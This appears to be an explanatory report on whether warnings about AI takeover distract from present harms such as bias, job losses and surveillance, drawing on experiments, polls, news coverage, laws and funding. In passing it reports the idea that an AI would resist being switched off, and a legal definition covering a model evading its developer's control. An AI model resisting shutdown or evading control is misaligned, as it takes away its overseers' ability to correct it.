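Each experiment had four groups. Three of them read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

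Participants then rated several possible harms. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

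| What people rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not lower people's estimates of its ability to cause present harms, and in February they raised them. In June, some participants also rated capability on a ten-point scale. The changes were +0.31 for existential harm and +0.14 for present harms, and neither was significant after correction.

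Only the fall of 0.42 in May fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The result is plausible, because people who have just read about extinction may think a biased algorithm matters less by comparison, but it did not recur in June. Judging from the reported figures, the true change in the June experiment was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among Americans. The June experiment included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect on them.

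People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the two as about equal in impact, even though human extinction would be worse than biased hiring software. They may not have taken the existential scenarios literally, which makes the impact ratings hard to interpret.

The experiment is good evidence that people can worry about both things at once, but much weaker evidence about newspapers or governments. Participants answered soon after reading a handful of headlines, whereas the distraction argument is about years of coverage. The results in the table also compare people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest, so readers may never hear of the arrest. A survey also doesn't measure how governments and foundations assign money and staff.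 In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, use critics' articles and interviews to reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction, such talk has four effects that together cause the distraction. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

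- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry better than the worry explains the money.
- **Executives dominate the policy debate.** They are prominent, but executives in many industries have been, usually while playing risks down, as tobacco companies did.
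- **Companies steer discussion towards the future.** The evidence for this is thin. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company took the feature offline instead of changing the subject.
- **Politicians legislate for the future.** In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They conclude that the argument that talk of takeover distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to spend time removing prejudice from training data, which someone worried about takeover might consider useless.

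Their strongest point is that critics often treat two things that happened together as cause and effect. But they ask for proof of a cause at each stage, which is a demanding test, and they generalise too quickly from a few cases. The California example is already out of date, because Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models in September 2025. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. His affiliation is relevant, but it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

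### Looking for displacement after 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an earlier attempt to check what happened to near-term concerns after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news in spring 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety community than to its critics. He or she considered each of the indicators weak evidence on its own.

| Indicator | What happened | Main weakness |
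| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At Britain's AI summit that November, three of the four sessions on risk were about catastrophic dangers | One order and one summit |
| Google searches | Interest in most of the ethics researchers and organisations checked held steady or rose | Searches follow the news, and many other things were in the news |
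| Twitter followers | Prominent ethics researchers gained followers at least as fast as before | A public quarrel can bring both sides followers without bringing either side resources |
| Grants | The Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023 | Foundations may have planned the later grants before the letters appeared |
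| Environmental campaigns | It is unclear whether concern about climate change has drawn attention from air pollution | Only an analogy |

A statistical model of the search data that controlled for general interest in AI showed no clear effect of searches about existential risk on searches for most other topics. But when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's campaign group, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches about copyright fell by the same amount, which could be a small case of distraction. These results depend on the assumption that only general interest in AI affected both sets of searches, which is unlikely to be true.

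These indicators count against the idea that work on near-term harms collapsed in 2023, but they can't show that it got as much support as it would have if nobody had talked about extinction. The table would look the same if grants to ethics organisations had grown by a tenth when they would otherwise have doubled.

Arvind Narayanan used to make the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He distinguishes between distracting individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, and distracting the coalitions that press for laws. He doesn't think either kind of distraction has happened, and says the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's campaigns, starting with Biden's order.

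### Researchers, hearings and institutes

Newer evidence covers where researchers put their effort. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, which works out to a rise from 4.6% to 6.0%. Ethics research grew faster than the field as a whole but far more slowly than safety research. At general AI and language-processing conferences, which reach the most engineers, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025.

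Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics, and the content of papers in the two fields gives this some support. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race. If safety research sets the standard for testing AI, companies might stop checking for racial bias even while ethics researchers keep publishing about it.

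The same data make it doubtful that ethics research is losing ground to research on takeover. Almost three quarters of the safety papers are about understanding what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Much of this work is useful for chatbots already on sale. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming, keeping control of AI, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons.

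Legislative time is harder to measure. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach concludes that the hearings sidelined present harms, but attributes this mainly to optimism. Industry witnesses, the largest group, promised cures for cancer and help with climate change, described AI's progress as unstoppable, and warned that strict rules would help China. Senators repeated much of this. If industry promises pushed present harms aside, less talk of extinction wouldn't have helped much. Leach identified themes and did not count minutes, so the study doesn't show how much time each subject got. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present concerns.

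O'Sullivan offers three examples of governments turning towards speculative dangers. Biden's order placed its firmest duties on developers of very large models, Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks, and the EU's AI Act has a section on risks from the most capable general models. But a section on future risks distracts from present harms only if it replaced measures against them, and the EU's bans on harmful present uses took effect six months before its rules for general models.

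The British example is stronger. In February 2025 the government renamed the taskforce's successor the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which is a near-term harm. But the institute also set up a team to study the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, so it was choosing among present harms as well as between present and future ones.

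### Do companies spread fear for profit?

Many critics also accuse AI companies of talking about doom because it benefits them. According to Bristow and colleagues, such talk might make products sound powerful, attract investors, give executives influence over policy, and let companies appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules on what they already sell. Whether companies have these motives is a separate question from whether the talk distracts from present harms, since sincere warnings could distract people and self-interested ones might not.

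On the left, O'Sullivan argues that the promise of superintelligence serves to justify huge valuations for companies without steady profits. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes an academic version of this argument, citing Worldcoin, an Altman venture marketed as the identity and payment system for a future full of AI. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) worries less about investors than about monopoly, and considers it more urgent to stop AI companies from deciding how they are governed.

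Some conservatives say much the same. On 14 September 2026, the columnist David Strom argued in *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies* that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted government oversight in exchange for protection from competitors, particularly open-weight models. A day later, in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, Strom said the companies wanted an outside non-profit to regulate the industry in practice. Coulter (2026) made the same accusation in the title *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*

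Strom thinks AI poses real dangers. *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, a column from the same week, lists fraud, cyberattacks, control of information, mass layoffs and a financial crash among them. Critics on the left have similar worries, but most of them want more regulation. Strom distrusts new regulation and would instead make companies pay for the damage they cause.

The two camps also disagree about what the companies want. O'Sullivan says the story of superintelligence requires "minimal regulation", while Strom says it is a campaign for a lot of regulation. Both would be partly right if a company wanted light rules for its current products and strict rules for future models that only a few firms can build.

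The evidence that the warnings serve to attract investment is mixed. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings, whereas a sales campaign should raise them. But stock-market traders may react differently from the private investors who fund AI companies, and a few days' prices are weak evidence. Strom's claim about a regulator seems overstated if it refers to evaluators such as METR, which cannot enforce anything.

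### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

Even if AI companies profit from fear of a machine takeover, the danger could still be real, just as burglary is real even though alarm companies have reason to exaggerate it.

What a motive does is make the warning weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on whether the company would have given the same warning if there were no danger:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

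Someone might put the chance of disaster at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If a company would warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, its warning multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the chance to about 14%. If it would warn 90% of the time in both cases, the chance stays at 10%. These figures are invented, but they show that a purely self-interested warning is a reason to leave our estimate unchanged, not to lower it.

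The sincerity of these warnings doesn't settle the question either. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks that the people giving them mean what they say, but that nobody else is obliged to believe them.

Critics can have financial motives too. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said in 2023 that speculation about the future should not crowd out present problems. At the time, Meta was releasing open-weight models that strict safety rules might have restricted. If a financial interest were enough to refute a warning about takeover, it would also refute Clegg's version of the distraction argument. It makes more sense to look at evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word, such as documented break-ins by AI agents, and at the reasoning of people who have no financial interest in the answer.

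### What would show regulatory capture?

Motives are directly relevant to the separate question of whether companies are getting rules that suit them. *Brainrot* (2026) defines regulatory capture as the process by which regulation comes to serve an industry or another special interest instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise ask those companies for help. Frightened lawmakers in a hurry may be especially likely to ask.

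Companies benefiting from a law isn't enough to show capture, because good rules can benefit a company too. Airlines gain from safety regulation that makes people willing to fly. Better evidence would be:

- A company asks for regulation in public and lobbies against it in private.
- A rule burdens smaller competitors or open-weight developers much more than its sponsors, without evidence that their models are more dangerous.
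- Officials adopt a company's wording over the objections of independent experts.
- Officials drop work on present harms after companies urge them to concentrate on catastrophe.

There is some evidence for the charge that AI companies prefer rules on future systems to rules on their current products. In June 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 from automatically counting as high-risk under the AI Act, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation.

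The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required safety measures against catastrophe from the largest models, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. If they had been spreading fear to get rules of this kind, they should have welcomed the bill, so their opposition counts against Strom's view, at least for 2024. It is consistent with O'Sullivan's view that companies want the prestige of dangerous technology without the regulation. Companies' positions may have changed since.

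People who disagree about takeover could still work together on regulatory capture. Stix and Maas list the vulnerability of AI institutions to capture among the subjects worth studying whatever one's other concerns, since a captured regulator would be bad at both preventing a catastrophe and protecting workers.

### The reverse charge

Some people who fear a catastrophe make the opposite complaint, that emphasis on present harms crowds out preparation for something worse. *Big bang, low bar* accuses critics, including the editors of *Nature*, of wanting to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. On this view, the editors used their 2023 editorial to try to draw attention away from a danger before anyone had shown it was small.

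A related worry is that fixing today's faults could make people overconfident. A company might remove the bias from a model, pass every fairness test, and then build a more capable model that it can't control. Safety advocates also complain that political hostility to work on bias has spread to their own field. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

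The reverse charge, that attention to present harms distracts from catastrophic risks, needs the same kind of evidence as the original and has less of it. Hoes and Gilardi's main result is that existential warnings leave concern about present harms intact, which doesn't tell us whether talk of present harms reduces concern about catastrophe. Silva counted 28 papers on the most catastrophic subjects and 4,226 on ethics, but safety researchers publish much of their work outside academic conferences, and the count doesn't show that ethics research kept the first number small. The American institute's new name is a sign of official distaste for the word "safety", but by itself doesn't show that anyone stopped preparing for a catastrophe to work on bias.

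## How have the public, the press and lawmakers weighted the two?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and many say it could threaten human survival. Far fewer treat AI as an important issue when they vote. Nearly all the polling below is American, and the results depend heavily on what pollsters ask.

### Polls on jobs

Three 2026 polls asked about jobs in slightly different ways. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults in March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 in June, and McClain and Park (2026) report the results in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a yearly survey run with Bentley University.

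| Poll | What people said AI would do | Share | Earlier share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | Decrease "the number of job opportunities for people" | 70% | 56% (April 2025) |
| Pew, 22–28 June | Lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years | 71% | 64% (2024) |
| Gallup, 2026 | Reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years | 79% | 73% (2025) |

Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. In the March poll, 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar figure for technology in general, 27%, up seven points in a year. These answers are consistent with the gloomier ones about the country, since most workers would keep their jobs even if AI eliminated one in ten.

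Concern about privacy is also widespread. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2026) in April, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. But Quinnipiac found Americans almost evenly split on whether the military should use AI for surveillance in the name of security, with 45% in favour and 44% against.

People also suspect AI companies of wanting power. CBS News (2026) asked in May what companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Some 78% said the companies were trying to "give themselves more power", and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers.

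### Polls on extinction

Results from polls about extinction range from about a quarter of the public to about three quarters. The four polls below come from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Franzen's column, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll with the same title as the one in March.

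| Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025, 1,770 adults | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Blue Rose Research, September 2026, about 2,300 responses | It is somewhat or very likely that advanced AI will eventually threaten humanity's survival | 64% |
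| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The wording gets milder down the table. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The two highest figures are also from September, when the subject was in the news, so the effects of wording and timing are hard to separate. Timing can't explain the gap between the first two figures, though. The 27% came about eight months after the 53%, and other polls show that people became more negative about AI over roughly that time.

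Blue Rose, the pollster, is a Democratic-aligned firm. Franzen notes that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, has accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

### Agreeing that a risk exists and giving it priority

The Argument also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not choose AI as one of their two issues.

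About 2% of people both expected AI to end humanity and listed AI, since 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it but didn't list AI. That means around 7% of those who expected extinction listed AI, compared with 5% or 6% of everybody else. Rounding makes these numbers approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether people put AI first.

People can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, and the question may have given them the idea. Choosing two issues forces them to leave out others, such as rent or health care. A voter might also think extinction likely but far off, or see nothing a politician could do about it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

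The 6% covers AI as a whole, so it is not evidence that voters care more about its near-term harms. A voter afraid of losing a job to AI may have chosen the economy, which would make job losses look less important to voters than they are. Priorities can also change quickly. Jain points out that polls didn't show how badly the end of the constitutional right to abortion would hurt Republicans until it happened in 2022.

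### How people rank specific concerns

Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, compared the dangers directly. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking recruited 403 Americans and asked how concerned they were about each of 16 possible problems, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The average answers gave this order for the concerns most relevant here:

| Rank | Concern |
| --- | --- |
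| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals |
| 3 | Authoritarian control, including surveillance |
| 4 | Lost jobs |
| 5 | Concentration of power |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 13 | Superintelligence |

The order is only approximate, since many neighbouring results are within each other's margin of error, but the top three were clearly ahead of everything from fifth place down. Superintelligence came near the bottom, though people were still more than "somewhat concerned" about it on average. Only the suffering of AI itself fell below that level.

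The ranking mixes near-term and distant worries. Bias, the problem that did most to launch the AI ethics community, ranked only three places above superintelligence. Gradual disempowerment, which the survey listed as "ceding control", ranked above both.

Half the participants read a longer description of each concern. For superintelligence, this meant imagining a billion AIs "working in close coordination with exactly the same goals", which is close to the popular idea of a hive mind. The longer descriptions made no clear difference to people's overall concern. People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the others, and each person's general level of concern accounted for about half the variation in answers. This fits the headline experiments described earlier, in which reading about extinction didn't make people care less about present harms.

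### What moves people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages might get people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages of about the same length, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

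Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last overall. It did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of the six.

The method makes people choose, so they can't simply agree with everything. But it measures only relative appeal, so a message that came last could still have persuaded many people if they had seen it alone. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could change its score considerably. Without one unpopular message about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have scored about average.

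The researchers, from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously and were looking for a better way to build support for reducing it, so they had no obvious reason to bias the test against messages about it. But their test shows which messages might work in a campaign, not how much people think each danger matters.

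Even jobs, the winning theme, might not produce much action. People in focus groups cared deeply about the issue but rarely connected their own job to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### What AI researchers think

AI researchers, like the public, are most worried about misinformation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern various scenarios deserved. About 86% said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people and 71% for worsening inequality.

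The same researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, was 5%. About 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey defined safety research as research mainly intended to reduce the risks of AI. That could include work on bias as well as on takeover, so both communities can cite the 70% as support.

Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts and a sample of ordinary Americans in 2024 and found that 25% of the experts and 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses. The two groups were equally concerned about biased decisions, at 55%.

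Many researchers also know little about the argument for an AI takeover. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the claim that an AI would resist being switched off. Experts who haven't come across this idea may have good reasons to doubt a takeover, but they can't have considered one of the main arguments for it. All three surveys came before the rapid progress of 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

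### What the press covers

Critics say that machine takeover dominates coverage of AI. Systematic counts of news articles suggest otherwise, at least up to 2025.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos, sorts the negative effects of AI mentioned in news coverage from 27 countries into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, harmful content, and effects on how people think. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. The balance also varied with the outlet's political leaning.

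A count like this gives every article equal weight, although a front-page story about extinction reaches far more people than a short item about a biased algorithm. The categories are also too broad to compare coverage of AI takeover with coverage of jobs or surveillance.

Another study, by Igor Ryazanov and colleagues, partly supports the critics. They examined 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites over the year centred on ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Coverage of AI grew tenfold in the six months after the release, and journalists more often linked AI with danger and more often quoted or discussed experts and political leaders. Coverage became more alarmed, but there was so much more of it overall that other harms did not necessarily receive less attention.

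Most news coverage of AI may be about companies and their products rather than harm. When J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford studied 760 articles from six British news outlets in 2018, nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. If the same is true today, stories about takeover and surveillance compete for space with product launches more than with each other.

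### September 2026

The fear of AI takeover received perhaps its greatest publicity so far in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed.

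The first reports show how much a striking detail can help a takeover story. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) was only a few sentences long when the story broke, and it included the claim that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei's proposals for outside inspectors were harder to summarize in a headline.

Republican leaders mostly dismissed the warnings. Franzen lists President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Defense Department among those who did, and the Guardian reported on 16 September that Vice President JD Vance had dismissed calls for regulation. Some Democrats disagreed, including Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the government had mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).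 Columnists on the left and right accused the companies of spreading fear to distract people or win favourable rules.

News sites also blurred the difference between believing that a danger exists and being afraid of it. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), was fairly careful. Two days later, Landymore (2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity, under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Many people believe nuclear weapons could destroy humanity but are not terrified from day to day.

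### Polls after the warnings

Concern about extinction seems to have risen after the warnings, but mainly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found in September 2026 that the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. With only two dates to compare, we can't tell how much of the change happened that month.

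General attitudes toward AI hardly changed. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, after three weeks of warnings, the figure was 53%.

The September poll also found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. This is the clearest evidence that Americans fear people with AI more than AI acting alone. It doesn't show that they put near-term harms first, because "humans using AI" would include a terrorist making a biological weapon as well as an employer cutting jobs.

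Most people want the government to address both concerns. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten said that protecting workers should be an extremely or very important government priority, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. They differed more about pace, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI was developing too quickly.

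Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Opposition is stronger when the question is specifically about superintelligence. Just before the November elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building it.

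Other issues still mattered more to voters than AI that November. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war with Iran as the top priorities. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that living costs were well ahead of AI, and cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. About the same share told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, but residents can ask a local council to reject a data centre.

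### What the laws address

Two-thirds of Americans told CBS News (2026) in May that government policy probably or certainly wouldn't ensure that people use AI appropriately. Lawmakers have nevertheless passed many AI laws, most of them about present harms. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures adopted by 38 American states in 2025 alone, very few of them about catastrophe.

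| Law | Present harms | Catastrophe or loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Strict rules for AI used in hiring, schools, credit and policing, as well as bans on some surveillance | Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Not its main purpose | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
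| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Not its main purpose | Similar duties from January 2027, with a state office to oversee them |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment (in force 2026) | Employers may not use AI that discriminates, and must tell people when they use it in decisions such as hiring | None |
| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Companies need consent before collecting face scans | None |
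| California's SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | None |

The laws on catastrophe treat loss of control as a serious risk. SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including cases where a model evades its developer's control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also lists loss of control as a risk developers should assess.

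But the American laws on catastrophe demand less than many laws on present harms. SB 53 mainly requires a company to write, publish and follow a safety plan. It doesn't forbid anyone to build a particular model, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Illinois lets people sue over their face scans, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one case. In the EU, a company can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide revenue for using AI for a banned purpose, compared with up to 3% for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

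Laws on present harms have been delayed more, however. The EU's rules for general models began to apply in August 2025. Most of its rules on hiring, credit and policing were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and postponed it the following year. These delays are weak support for the distraction argument, because both can be explained without any concern about machine takeover. The Commission said that technical standards weren't ready, and businesses had lobbied hard against Colorado's law.

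The federal government has put pressure on both kinds of state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy of light regulation. The order criticised Colorado's law by name and said that a proposed federal law overriding state rules should leave child safety laws alone. That exemption fits the strong results for messages about children in Trippenbach and colleagues' test.

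The public would apparently accept stricter rules of either kind. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found in August that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

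### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 several non-profit organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal reported that they were suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs cite company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

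Public Citizen has also campaigned against deepfakes in elections, so it is hard to place in either camp. The lawsuit counts against the theory that executives talk about extinction because it helps their business, since the plaintiffs are using that talk to try to shut part of the business down. An executive might still have expected to gain from such talk and miscalculated.

People suing over present harms can usually show an injury, such as being jailed after a false face match, but the plaintiffs cannot yet show one from a future takeover. California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to fighting the practice it is challenging, which may help the non-profits get a hearing. They would still have to persuade a judge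 that developing the models is unlawful or unfair, and that a court should be the one to stop it.

### Where the money goes

Spending would be a better measure of priorities than polls, but there are no reliable totals for either kind of work. Published figures suggest that charitable funding for the two is broadly similar. Stephen McAleese, who has compiled estimates of AI safety funding, estimated that the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, spent about $46 million in 2023. That November, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including its effects on workers and democracy. In October 2025 a group of foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year programme worth $500 million, or about $100 million a year.

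These figures aren't strictly comparable, because McAleese's covers one donor in one year and Humanity AI funds work on education and the arts as well as on harms. Still, they don't support the idea that donors have abandoned present concerns for distant ones.

Government spending is harder to compare. Britain gave its taskforce on advanced AI £100 million in 2023, a figure that is easy to find because the taskforce was a new body with its own budget. Regulators usually pay for investigations into biased hiring software or unlawful surveillance from general budgets that also cover cases that don't involve AI. Counting only the specialised institutes would therefore overstate governments' interest in catastrophe.

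AI companies probably spend more on safety than the charities do, but they don't publish enough detail to show how much goes to preventing an AI takeover and how much to making current products safe. Either amount is small compared with what the industry spends on building AI. The largest technology companies put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres and other capital projects in 2025.

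## How should a possible catastrophe be weighed against harm happening now?

A foundation worried about AI could pay lawyers to represent people arrested after a false face match, or researchers trying to keep future systems under control. It could count the people it helped in court, but it would probably never find out whether the researchers had prevented anything. Philosophers and economists often compare such options by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

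### An invented example

Suppose one programme is certain to save 10,000 lives. Another costs the same and slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. They have equal expected value if the other programme lowers that chance by:

10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 in a million

If the chance of catastrophe started at 10%, the programme would only have to bring it down to 9.999875%. This is why people who fear a takeover think even slight progress against it could be worth a great deal. Counting future generations would make the required reduction even smaller.

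The verdict flips if the reduction is ten times smaller:

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Better programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5 in a million | 100,000 | Preventing catastrophe |
| 1.25 in a million | 10,000 | Neither |
| 0.125 in a million | 1,000 | The certain rescue |

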